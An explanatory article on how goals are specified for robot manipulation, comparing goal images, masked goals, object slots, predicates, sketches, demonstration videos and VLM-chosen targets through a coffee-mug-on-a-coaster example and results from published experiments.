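# Specifying robot goals with partial images, object targets, sketches and demonstration videos

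## What does a robot goal have to say, and why is a picture of the finished scene not enough?

A goal specification is what a user gives a robot to show what they want. It can be a sentence, a photograph, a list of coordinates, a drawing, or a video of somebody doing the job. Robots that handle objects need one because the same arm at the same table could do many different things. In research on learned robot control, a common choice is the goal image, a picture of the whole scene as it should look at the end. A goal image shows precisely where things should go, but it also fixes details that don't matter to the user and doesn't show how to reach that scene. Researchers have therefore tried other formats, including images in which only some pixels count, drawn paths, and demonstration videos.

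One household job will do to compare them. A full mug of coffee stands on a desk, along with a coaster, a laptop, a vase and a pen. The user wants this:

1. The mug ends up on the coaster, with the handle pointing any way.
2. No coffee spills.
3. The mug never passes over the laptop.
4. The vase stays where it is.
5. The pen may end up anywhere.

A photograph taken afterwards would show whether the robot had met the requirements for the mug and the vase. It would not show whether the mug had crossed the laptop or gone round it, because the desk looks the same either way if nothing dripped. It would show a puddle, but not a drop spilled on the floor out of frame. The robot may choose where the pen goes, so aiming for one particular place wastes effort and may knock something over on the way.

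Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use almost the same job as a test in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their simulated arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The scene also includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which are irrelevant to the task. The relevant features are the distance to the laptop and to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. They score a path by adding up these features over every state along it, so a cup that tilts halfway along loses points even if it arrives in the right place.

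### Two ways a goal gets into the controls

A policy is a learned controller that takes in what the robot observes and outputs actions. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes a goal $g$ as a further input. To train one by imitation, engineers need examples of a situation, an action and the goal that the action served, and recordings of robots rarely come with the goal attached. Hindsight labelling gets round this. Take a moment $t$ in a recording, pick a later moment, and declare that the later state was the goal all along. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) treats the relabelled recordings as expert demonstrations and has the policy copy them. In the notation of Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, the training maximises

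$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')\right], \qquad g' = s_{t+i}.$$

If the outcome of a recorded attempt is treated as its goal, an arm that aimed for the coaster but left the mug by the keyboard has given a successful demonstration of leaving the mug by the keyboard. *SplatWAM* (2026), a paper on 3D scene prediction for robots, still uses this method, drawing each goal from the hundred frames after a training window.

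When the label is a camera frame, it includes the pen wherever it lay, and nothing in the data marks which pixels the operator meant. The method also learns only from positive examples, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it discards what a failed attempt could teach about the original goal. They add a second training signal that penalises ending far from that goal, but this signal also depends only on where the attempt ended. A recording in which the mug passes over the laptop therefore still counts as a good example of moving the mug to the other side.

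Many recent policies start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, points or boxes. Engineers fine-tune the VLM to output robot actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to a system called RT-2. Most VLAs take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own joint state. Some also accept pictures as instructions. One recent model, $\pi_{0.7}$, accepts images of a task's intermediate stages. In two-level systems, the upper model may pass the lower one a short text, a 2D path or a goal frame, so designers also have to choose a format for goals passed between the two models.

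Goal images can steer a policy well. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) froze a trained policy and changed only the goal image, and the robot tidied a table of several objects into different arrangements. The paper also tested goal photographs that showed human hands instead of grippers, and reports results consistent with the policy responding to the arrangement of the objects despite that difference.

The other way in is search. A world model predicts what will follow from the robot's actions, and a planner tries out action sequences inside it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version for a tabletop arm. An encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of number vectors, converts the current frame into $z_k$ and the goal image into $z_g$. For a candidate sequence of actions $\hat{a}_{1:T}$ the model $P$ predicts the grid $T$ steps ahead, starting from the gripper's current state $s_k$, and the planner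 looks for the sequence that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 .$$

The robot carries out the first action, looks again and replans. On arms in two labs that were not in the training data, this planner succeeded in 80% of trials at picking up a cup and placing it. Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that the experimenters had fine-tuned with hindsight labels, succeeded in 15%.

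The planner needed more than a picture of the finished scene to do pick-and-place. The experimenters had to supply part of the route, as three images (cup in the gripper, cup near its destination, cup in place) and a fixed number of steps for each.

A picture of the finished scene is not enough partly because closeness between pictures is a poor guide to progress. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) start with a planning cost that averages the squared difference from the goal over all 256 patches of the image. In one of their environments, a ball has to pass through a doorway in a wall, but it looks nearly right when it is just across the wall from the goal. Planning succeeded in 27 of 50 cases, including only 4 of the 23 where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal. After they used the planner's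 own attempts to fit a small correction to the cost, it succeeded in 49 of the 50 cases, including 22 of those 23.

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault. When an object's current and goal positions don't overlap in the image, a patch-by-patch comparison barely reflects the distance between them. On 108 robot-arm cases, a baseline using that comparison succeeded 35.2% of the time. A better predictor raised this to 58.3%, and dividing the scene into object-like regions and measuring how far each must move raised it to 86.1%. Both changes get the robot to the pictured scene more often, but neither lets the user say that the pen's position in the picture was accidental.

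A model can generate the goal image so that the user doesn't have to take a photo. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) has a model do this from the instruction and the current view, and argues that the image turns a vague instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster" into an explicit geometric target. The image editors that scored best on image quality led to worse robot performance than much smaller models fine-tuned for the task. *PILOT* (2026) uses a video model to predict a series of intermediate images for the planner to reach in turn. A generated image still has to show any pen in the scene at a particular spot, even if the user doesn't care where it lies, and the generator determines that spot.

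### States, acceptable sets and specifications

To say exactly what a picture gets wrong takes some notation, and Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, provide it. They treat the world as $n$ rigid parts. Each part has an object pose, meaning its position and orientation, six numbers in all. A state of the world is one pose for every part:

$$S = S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n, \qquad S_i = SE(3) = \mathbb{R}^3 \times SO(3),$$

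where $\mathbb{R}^3$ holds the positions and $SO(3)$ the rotations. If the laptop counts as one rigid piece, the desk with its five objects comes to thirty numbers. The task begins in a state $s_0$ and should end in some member of the acceptable set $S^* \subseteq S$, which contains every final state the user would be content with. One convenient way to pin down $S^*$ is a list of predicates, statements about objects that are true or false of a state.

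$S^*$ requires the mug to be upright and its position to be correct to within the coaster's width, which constrains five of the mug's six numbers. The sixth, rotation about the vertical, is free. All six of the vase's numbers must match their values in $s_0$ to within a tolerance, and the pen's six can take any physically possible values. So $S^*$ is a large set, and a photograph shows one member of it.

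The robot never sees $S^*$. It gets a goal specification

$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*),$$

where the function $\phi$ stands for the chosen format. The starting state belongs in there because a wish like "the vase stays where it is" means nothing without it. Batra and colleagues name five kinds of $g$. A geometric goal gives coordinates, or the movement each listed object should undergo. An image goal is a picture of a state in $S^*$, and a language goal describes the state in words. With an experience goal, the robot explores the finished scene beforehand and later has to make it like that again. A predicate goal lists statements that must come out true, such as on(mug, coaster), a form they consider handier for machines than for people.

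Batra and colleagues deliberately take no stand on the states a robot passes through on its way to the goal, and they exclude liquids altogether, so $S$ does not include the coffee. The scheme therefore leaves out both the laptop and the spilling, though its scoring does add a "do no harm" test for objects outside the task.

The solution is to define the acceptable set over ways of acting as well as final states. Suppose a path $\xi = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$ takes the mug around the laptop, another path $\xi'$ takes it over the top, and both end in the same $s_T$. The user accepts only the first. A specification that depends only on $s_T$ must accept both or reject both, even if it uses a sharper photograph or a second camera.

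In a trained policy, the route then comes from the policy prior, which is what the policy tends to do when nobody steers it. A planner picks the action sequence that scores best under the cost $\mathcal{E}$ above, which has no term for laptops.

### Too much and too little at once

$A(g)$ is the set of outcomes that fit a specification $g$. The specification is over-specified if it rules out an outcome the user would accept, so that part of $S^*$ lies outside $A(g)$. It is under-specified if it admits an outcome the user would reject, so that part of $A(g)$ lies outside $S^*$. A single specification can be both over-specified and under-specified.

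A goal image of the desk specifies both too much and too little. To match it, the robot must put the pen exactly where it lay when the picture was taken and point the mug's handle the same way. But the vase may be hidden behind the laptop's screen, and an opaque mug seen from the side looks the same full or empty. Batra and colleagues warn that a goal image may be under-specified, because objects out of view could be anywhere and because a picture is bad at showing that one thing should sit inside another. They suggest using several views as a partial remedy. Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, call goal images over-specified on the end state, since they define an entire configuration down to irrelevant background pixels. The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different parts of the scene.

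How tightly a picture constrains the robot also depends on the system using it. A planner that takes every patch of the image into account requires the pen to be where the picture shows it, but a policy that has learned to ignore backgrounds may not.

The excess detail in a goal image may do harm in practice. Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, trained a robot arm to push blocks, using goal images in one version and two clicked points plus a label for the type of push in another. With three blocks on the table and one to move, the clicked-point version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the goal-image version in 4. Across all five cluttered settings, the totals were 31 of 50 and 19 of 50. To make each goal image, a person first did the task by hand. The researchers suspect that the gap arises because it is easy to nudge a neighbouring block in clutter,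 and the policy then treats that movement as part of the task.

That is the failure one would predict for the pen, but the experiment does not isolate it. The goal image already trailed by 60% to 85% with a single block on the table and no neighbour to nudge. Some of the gap surely arises because the policy with clicked points was also given the type of push, while the goal-image policy had to infer it from the picture. A cleaner test would compare goal photographs with and without the nudges.

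### Placing the formats

Gu and colleagues, whose own system steers an arm with a drawn line, sort goal formats by how much they specify and by whether they describe only the end state or the whole path. The table applies both criteria to the formats in use. Gu and colleagues classify language, object-centric forms, goal images, drawn paths and video, and the remaining rows follow from what each format contains. In a masked goal, only the marked pixels or objects count. A point cloud is a set of 3D points on the surfaces of objects. A scene sketch is a drawing of how the scene should look at the end, and a trajectory sketch is a line on the camera image showing how the gripper should move.

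| Format | Describes | How much it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Usually the end state | Little; many end states fit |
| Predicates | End state | Only the stated relations |
| Scene sketch | End state | Rough layout |
| Object poses, point clouds | End state | Exact geometry of the listed objects |
| Masked goal | End state | Everything inside the mask |
| Goal image | End state | Everything in view |
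| Trajectory sketch | Whole path | Rough course of the gripper |
| Demonstration video | Whole path | Everything in view, at every moment |

Language fits the scheme loosely. Most instructions to robots specify only a result, but an instruction can also restrict the path, as in "Don't go over the laptop."

The last two rows add the route, but not which features of it matter. A video of a hand carrying the mug round the left side of the laptop fits both "stay clear of the laptop" and "always go left". So the means can be over-specified in the same way as the pen. *Distill* (2026), a paper on how people instruct robots, cites earlier findings that users naturally think of tasks as steps rather than outcomes. Its interface therefore asks, for each step, whether the user cares about that specific action or only about what it achieves. In its hospital example, the robot may have been told to deliver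 ibuprofen to the doctor when the user only needs the doctor to have it, and a nurse could hand it over.

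## What should the robot do with the parts of the scene that a masked goal leaves out?

A masked goal ignores the pen because the user marks only the mug on its coaster in the goal image (or a VLM chooses what to mark). But the vase is also unmarked, and the user wants it to stay put. The robot therefore needs a separate rule for unmarked things.

Papers on robot goals use the word "mask" for two different things. A goal mask marks which pixels of the goal image count, such as those where the mug should end up, so it includes a destination. A target mask marks the object in the current camera image that the robot should act on, and it follows the mug as the mug or the camera moves. It doesn't specify what to do with the mug, which the robot usually learns in training.

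### Distances that ignore part of the picture

Let $x$ be the current image, $g$ the goal image, and $M_i$ a number that is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. The masked distance is

$$d_M(x, g) = \sum_i M_i\,(x_i - g_i)^2 .$$

Suppose a planner measures the distance to a goal image by summing the squared differences over 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If a cloud passes and every pixel changes by 0.1, the distance without a mask is $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$. If the mug is missing from the coaster, 200 pixels differ by 0.3 each, which adds $200 \times 0.3^2 = 18$. The mug would probably be in view somewhere else, adding roughly another 18. The planner would therefore rank a sunny desk with no mug on the coaster above a correct desk under a cloud. If the mask keeps only those 200 pixels, the change in lighting adds 2 and the missing mug still adds 18.

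The mask does not fix other faults in the comparison. As in the patch comparisons that Wen and colleagues criticise, a mug 10 cm from the coaster gets the same score, here 18, as one 40 cm away if neither overlaps the marked pixels. Everything inside the mask still counts, including the handle. Leaving the handle's pixels unmarked helps only partly, because a handle that points at the camera appears in front of the mug's body, where the pixels are still marked.

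One response is to compare learned descriptions of the images instead of pixels. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) uses an encoder $e$ that turns each image into a short list of numbers. It rewards the robot for a small distance $\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert_A$ between the current image $s$ and the goal image $g$, where the matrix $A$ weights the numbers. Setting some of the weights to zero would mask part of the description, though equal weights worked best in the paper's experiments. An ordinary encoder also has no particular number that stands for the pen, so there may be no weight to set to zero to leave it out.

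*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) tackles that problem by training the encoder so that each number tracks a separate property of the scene. The user lists the properties that matter, $\mathcal{I}$, and the robot's reward is the negative distance over those alone:

$$r = -\lVert e_{\mathcal{I}}(s) - e_{\mathcal{I}}(g) \rVert_2 .$$

With a good enough encoder, a user could include the mug's position in the goal and leave out the pen's position and the direction of the mug's handle. A pixel mask can't separate the mug's position from the direction of its handle.

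### Free, fixed or unknown

All these distances give unmarked things a weight of zero, so they can change freely. This leaves the goal under-specified, because the set of outcomes that fit it, $A(g)$, contains every state with the mug on the coaster, including those with the vase broken on the floor.

The opposite reading is that everything the user didn't mark must stay as it is. This protects the vase, but it over-specifies the goal, because $A(g)$ excludes any state in which the pen has moved. If the pen is on the coaster, no outcome is acceptable.

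The robot should treat the vase as fixed and the pen as free to move, so no single rule for everything outside the mask works for both. A mask made of zeros and ones can't represent this difference because it gives both objects the same value.

The fixed reading also has to apply to objects rather than pixels. The pixels where the mug used to stand must change to show bare desk, and the shadows and the arm also move.

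A softer version penalises the robot for changes instead of forbidding them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) lists this among existing approaches and describes it as minimising deviation from a baseline. The robot would then move the pen off the coaster if the job was worth more than the penalty. But someone has to set the penalty, and the right one for the pen is far too low for the vase. A crude version can also penalise the robot for changes other people make. If a colleague borrows the pen, the desk no longer matches its starting state, so the robot has a reason to fetch the pen back.

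The remaining option is to treat an unmarked object as unknown, neither permitted nor forbidden. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, hold that a trustworthy agent should change only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted. Their agent plans within those permissions and can ask about features the user never mentioned. It chooses its questions by minimax regret, which means it minimizes the largest possible shortfall from a poor choice. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for an algorithm that asks about as few side effects as possible before either finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

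This seems the best default for the desk. The robot has to ask about the pen if the pen is on the coaster, but it never needs to ask about the vase if it can reach the mug without touching the vase. It only asks about what is in the way, so on most desks it would ask few questions. However, the method starts from a list of features that could change, and a robot with a camera has to build that list itself.

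Examples could replace some of the questions. Batra and colleagues suggest that a robot that explores the finished scene beforehand could also explore scenes that don't meet the goal, to learn which attributes are important. If a robot were shown several acceptable desks, with the pen in a different place each time and the vase always in the same spot, it would have some evidence that the vase's position matters more than the pen's.

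### The "do no harm" test

Batra and colleagues' "do no harm" test applies the fixed reading to scoring. Their main score is the percentage of goal tests that the robot passes, such as whether each listed object is close enough to its target. They argue that a robot should get no credit for putting the right things in the right places if it makes a mess of the rest, so it scores zero unless it also passes a single yes-or-no test covering the objects outside the task. In the simple version, every such object must still be where it started, to within a threshold.

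They suggest measuring this by intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by an object's starting and final positions divided by the total volume the two cover. If a box-shaped object of width $w$ slides sideways by $d$, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - d}{w + d} .$$

They leave the threshold for bystander objects to whoever designs the task. Their simulated room-tidying task requires objects that the robot is supposed to move to have an IoU above 50% with their correct placement, and doors and lids to be within 20% of the correct degree of opening. The episode fails if the robot changes anything that should have stayed the same. Applied to the vase, a 50% threshold would allow a slide of up to a third of its width, or 4 cm for a vase 12 cm across. That may be too much if the vase is at the edge of the desk, even if it is fine in the middle.

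The simple test would fail a robot for moving the pen. Batra and colleagues foresee this and let the designer tune the test for each object, since some objects can move without anyone minding. Someone then has to specify which objects those are, because the mask doesn't. They also mention checking the greatest acceleration or force on each object, which would catch a robot that knocked the vase over and stood it up again, even though a check on final positions alone would miss it.

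Researchers run this test to see whether the robot disturbed the vase only after the robot has finished, so it doesn't help the robot know beforehand that the vase matters. Batra and colleagues think a useful robot must work out for itself how far its interactions should extend.

### Masks that follow the target

The experiments with target masks test the narrower question of whether a mask is a good way to point at an object. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to reach for and grasp one object among several. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At every step, the policy received an image from a camera on the arm and a black image with a white box where the target was.

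They compared this with indicating the target by a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1 in the target's slot) or by a stock picture of the object. They trained the policies on five objects, then tested them on those five and three new ones.

| How the robot learned which object to grasp | Success, familiar objects | Success, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 13% | 20% |
| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
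| Exact mask from the simulator | 89% | 90% |

The likely reason for the result in the last row is that the policy only has to learn to go to the white box, which looks much the same for an apple and a flask. But "grasp" overstates the result, because a trial counted as a success once one side of the gripper touched the object. The picture was also a generic view of the object rather than a goal image of a finished scene, so we can't tell from the table whether masks work better than goal images for rearranging a desk.

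Exact masks are available only in simulation. When the same policy used masks from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, it succeeded with new objects in 82% of trials if the target was alone on the table. Success fell to 79% with two objects on the table and 67% with three. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector marking the wrong object. A policy trained on the detector's masks from the start had a success rate of 21%, even with familiar objects.

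In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with two simulated arms and 20 everyday objects, five of which they kept out of training. They trained each method eleven times from different random starts. A trial succeeded if the gripper came within 10 cm of the target. Policies with exact masks averaged 99.9% success on both familiar and new objects, over 5,500 trials. Policies that received the target's exact 3D coordinates averaged 98.9% on familiar objects and 98.8% on new ones. Policies given one-hot codes, text descriptions or close-up photographs of the target learned poorly.

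Coordinates had an advantage over target masks on a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a coloured sticker on a wall. A mask is blank when the target is out of view, so the robot using one had to turn round and look for the sticker first, whereas coordinates always gave the sticker's position.

The mask can also supply the reward. With the camera on the arm, the target fills more of the image as the gripper gets closer. If the mask covers a fraction $R'$ of the image, the reward is

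$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1 ,$$

which gives about 0.24 when the mask covers 5% of the image and 0.76 when it covers 20%. In simulation, this worked about as well as a reward based on true distance.

For a harder task, lifting an object 30 cm off the table, the reward counted the mask only when it lay between the gripper's fingers. With this reward, nine of eleven training runs reached over 90% success, compared with two of eleven runs that used 3D coordinates and a distance reward. The two setups differ in both goal format and reward. Shahriar and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the reward, since a distance reward doesn't reward the arm for lining up its fingers.

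The next tests used real arms. A policy trained in simulation, with Grounding DINO supplying the masks, got within 15 cm of the target in 96% of 25 trials with familiar objects, and in 92% for each of two sets of new ones. That shows the robot can find the right object, but a 15 cm margin doesn't show that it can reach it precisely. A second arm, trained from scratch in the real world, learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps using a detector called Detic. It failed with Grounding DINO because false detections also earned reward, so the policy learned to move toward them.

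Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the mask alone lets the robot reach for things but doesn't give it a full manipulation skill. For example, a box around a cup doesn't distinguish the handle from the middle. It also leaves out the coaster, so the robot would need a second mask for the destination, or some other goal, to put the cup there.

These experiments in effect use the free reading for the unmarked parts of the scene. The lifting reward has terms for reaching, touching and raising the target, but no penalty for knocking over nearby objects. The policy receives the whole colour image, so it could learn to avoid a vase, but only if hitting the vase interfered with reaching the target. Success in both studies depended only on the target, so an attempt could have counted as successful even if the arm swept the vase aside.

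### Goals made of objects

Some world models divide a scene into slots, lists of numbers that are each meant to describe one object. An attention mechanism divides the image patches among the slots, so the more of a patch one slot gets, the less is left for the others. In principle, a user could then mark the mug's slot and ignore the pen's, without outlining either object.

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, use four slots of 128 numbers each for Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to push a T-shaped block into a target pose. (Their title refers to masking, but this is a training method that hides an object's recent history so that the model has to infer it from the other objects. It has nothing to do with marking a goal.) The planner works much like the one in V-JEPA 2, but it compares predicted slots $\hat{s}$ with the slots $s_g$ of the goal image.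 Slots don't always come out in the same order, so an algorithm called Hungarian matching first finds the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ with the smallest total distance. The cost is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,\sigma(i)} - s_g^{\,i} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Planning succeeded 88.67% of the time, compared with 91.33% for a model that compares image patches. But it was more than eight times faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 attempts instead of 5,763.

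Every image yields exactly four slots, so every slot gets a partner. This is convenient for the algorithm but causes problems when the goal is partial. If the goal picture doesn't show the pen, the pen's slot is still paired with whatever is left, perhaps a piece of background, and the distance between them is added to the cost. The cost also depends on whether the pusher finishes where the picture shows it, even if the user cares only about the block.

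Slot-JEPA, built by Wen and colleagues, extracts 16 slots from a set of reference images and uses the same slots, in the same order, to describe the current scene, the predicted scene and the goal. Only the slots' masks change, which map where each slot appears in the image. The planner scores a predicted scene mainly by the effort of moving each mask from its predicted place to its place in the goal, where effort grows as the square of the distance. When the researchers removed this transport term from planning and kept only a patch-by-patch comparison of masks, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 82%.

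Masks can grow or shrink when one object hides another, so the calculation also lets parts of a mask appear or vanish at a price, $\rho$. This has a useful consequence for objects missing from the goal picture. If the pen's goal mask is empty, there is nowhere to move its current mask $p$, and the transport cost comes to

$$\rho \sum_i p_i .$$

That depends on how much of the image the pen covers, not on where it lies. A goal photograph taken with the pen off the desk would therefore come close to leaving the pen's position unspecified, although the planner would do slightly better by hiding the pen or knocking it out of view. Wen and colleagues did not test this.

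A slot's weight in the cost function depends on how much its mask differs between a reference image and the goal, relative to the average over all slots. The weights run from 0.05 to 5, which keeps static background from dominating. In the mug task, the user wants the vase left alone, but because it stands in the same place before and after, its weight is only 0.05, while the mug's may reach 5. Shifting the vase would then add about a hundredth as much to the cost function as shifting the mug by the same amount. If the pen happened to lie somewhere new when the user took the goal picture, its slot gets extra weight, even though the user doesn't care where the pen is.

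In its maze tasks, Slot-JEPA finds the slots that barely change when the agent acts, treats them as walls, and adds a penalty for moving an object's mask through them. The robot-arm experiments don't use this penalty.

Both systems take a whole picture as the goal and compare every slot, so neither plans towards a chosen subset of objects. The selective reward in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* comes closer, but it trains a policy instead of guiding a planner, and it selects properties of the scene rather than objects. Selecting objects would take only a small change to Slot-JEPA's cost function, which already has a weight for each slot that the user could set by hand. For the mug job, the cost function would compare the mug's slot with the goal picture and the vase's slot with the *starting* picture, and give the pen's slot no weight.

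This would depend on each slot matching one object, but Wen and colleagues warn that a slot may merge several objects or cover only part of one. A user who switched off the pen's slot might therefore also switch off the vase.

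## Can a vision-language model decide which objects matter?

Marking objects by hand is tedious, so several research groups have a vision-language model (VLM) do it. Given "put the mug on the coaster", a VLM can usually find the mug and the coaster, and its marks make robots much better at reaching for the right object. It could probably also pick out objects the instruction doesn't mention, such as the laptop and the vase, but most published systems don't use it for this.

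The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The user gives an instruction, and the robot takes a camera image.
2. A VLM takes in both and names the relevant objects, points at them or draws boxes round them.
3. A segmenter, a network that outlines objects, turns each point or box into a mask. Some systems skip this and use the point itself.
4. The policy or planner receives the result.

In the strict version of the last step, the policy receives only the marked objects, so its input doesn't include a vase that the VLM left out. In the loose version, the policy receives the full camera image with the marks added. This input includes the vase, but nothing in it identifies the vase as something to avoid.

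### From one pixel to a moving target

In *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, Stone, Xiao and colleagues (2023) built MOO, an early, loose version of this approach. Its instructions follow templates such as "move X near Y". MOO extracts the object names from the instruction, and a detector looks for those objects in the first camera frame. MOO then marks their locations in a mask, which is a blank image with one pixel set to 1.0 at the centre of the first object and, if there is a second object, one set to 0.5 at its centre. The policy gets this mask, the camera image and the verb, but not the objects' names.

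After training on demonstrations with 106 objects, a real robot succeeded in 98% of attempts to pick up familiar objects and 79% of attempts with objects that weren't in the demonstrations. In a small test of five tasks, Stone and colleagues also deliberately misplaced the pixel. The robot completed all five tasks with the pixel at the object's centre, four with it off-centre, and three with it off the object. Sometimes the arm reached for the wrong spot and then corrected itself, presumably because the policy still received an image of the whole scene.

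In MOO, the user names the relevant objects, so the detector doesn't have to choose them. In *RoboGround* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the VLM may have to infer which object the user means, because the instructions identify the target by its appearance, by its position relative to other things, or only through an everyday situation. The VLM produces one mask for the target and one for the place where it should go. The researchers compared policies with no masks, with the VLM's masks and with exact masks from the simulator, using 50 trials for each kind of instruction in simulated kitchens with up to ten distracting objects.

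| How the instruction identifies the target | No masks | VLM's masks | Exact masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| Appearance | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Position | 20% | 38% | 44% |
| Everyday situation | 12% | 36% | 42% |

On the three harder kinds, the VLM's masks delivered at least three quarters of the gain from exact masks. This is surprising because their average overlap with the true masks (IoU) was only 48% after fine-tuning. A VLM could get that average by outlining the right objects sloppily or by outlining the wrong object half the time, and sloppy outlines probably do less damage.

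Even when the robot chose the right object, it often failed to complete the task. In the main experiments, the gripper touched the correct target in 76% to 81% of trials with the harder instructions, but the robot completed the task in only 30% to 34%.

In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) measured how much marking objects helps when the marks are always correct. They fine-tuned one VLA on full instructions and another on just the sentence "Pick the object and place it", with the target coloured green and the destination blue in the camera images. The simulator supplied the colours and updated them at every step. On 16 kitchen tasks, the model with coloured images succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the model with full instructions. When the researchers added three random objects near the target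 in the eight tasks with room for them, the success rates were 20% with coloured images and 11% with full instructions.

MOO and RoboGround run their VLM once, at the start, while *Atomic Policy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses VLMs throughout the task. A VLM describes the scene and the goal as predicates, and a planner turns them into phases, such as grasping a drawer handle, opening the drawer and picking up the blue cube. For each phase with a target, a pointing model takes a prompt like "Point to the blue cube" and returns one point in the image. The system repeats the prompt during execution so that the point can follow the target. Another VLM checks whether the phase is finished and can trigger a new plan. In a simulated drawer task, removing the points but keeping the planning cut success from 64.0% to 4.4%.

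Points can also reduce success if the robot isn't told which one to act on. In a test of picking up one object and putting it next to another, a fine-tuned VLA succeeded in 43.5% of trials with the instruction alone. Adding one point for the object and one for the destination, both fixed at the first frame, lowered success to 27.5%. With a point for each phase, plus planning and checking, success rose to 48.5%, so that gain over the instruction alone isn't due only to the points. The drop to 27.5% suggests that marking the relevant objects isn't enough, and that the policy also needs to be told what each one is for.

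A strong VLM may not need a separate step for selecting objects. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra output gripper movements directly from the camera images, without training it on the tasks. It succeeded in 98.0% of trials at pushing five blocks to their targets, compared with 86.3% for Atomic Policy, but in only 52% of trials on the drawer task, compared with 60% for Atomic Policy. Direct control also has the drawback of giving the user no list of relevant objects to check.

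### Choosing relations instead of objects

*VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to choose which distances should guide the robot's motion. It steers a trained policy without changing the policy's weights. The system retrieves a recording of a successful run on a similar task and splits it into phases, such as reaching and carrying. For each phase, the VLM selects pairs such as a fingertip and a soup can, or the can and a basket. The system then nudges the policy's actions so that the distance between the two items in each pair changes as it did in the recording.

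The VLM also writes sub-goal constraints, which are short formulas that should hold at the end of a phase before the next one begins. In one example, both fingertips have to be within 8 cm of the can:

$$\max\left(\lVert p_{\text{left}} - p_{\text{can}} \rVert,\ \lVert p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{can}} \rVert\right) - 0.08 \le 0 .$$

In simulation, this raised success from 26.3% to 40.8% on tasks with a changed goal, and from 26.3% to 34.3% when objects had moved. In those runs, the simulator supplied the objects' outlines and names. When a VLM had to find the objects itself, success fell to 24.8% and 24.5%, slightly below the 26.3% without steering.

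The method held up better on a real arm trained only to put cables in a bag. With a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table, the unsteered policy grasped the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials. With steering, it grasped the wrong object only once, even though a VLM was finding the objects. Having only three objects to tell apart may have helped.

### Leaving things out of the robot's view

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict version of the pipeline. Its method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), prompts GPT-4 with the instruction and one object type or colour at a time, for a yes or no answer on whether it belongs in the robot's view of the scene. LGA then sets the pixels of the chosen objects to one and all other pixels to zero. The policy learns from these masks and does not receive the instruction.

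The tests covered 13 simulated tasks, with instructions as loose as picking up "something to drink water out of". For the same number of demonstrations, the LGA policies did better than policies trained on full images. Eighteen people also drew up lists of relevant features, both from scratch and by editing GPT-4's suggestions. Policies trained on GPT-4's unedited lists did about as well as those trained on the edited ones. So GPT-4's choices were good enough for these tasks, but this result doesn't show how often GPT-4 and the participants agreed about a particular object.

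In two of the tasks, one object mattered only as an obstacle. One of these tasks was to sweep a block without touching a pan. LGA's mask can therefore include objects to avoid, at least when the instruction names them. But the mask gives the block and the pan the same value, so the policy has to learn from demonstrations which to sweep and which to avoid. Peng and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a map with graded values could mark areas to avoid.

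*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses obstacles that the user doesn't mention. For example, if the instruction is to throw away a can, language-guided abstraction (LGA) drops a nearby laptop from the robot's view unless the user adds something like "avoid electronics". The paper's extension of LGA is meant to infer the missing preference from demonstrations.

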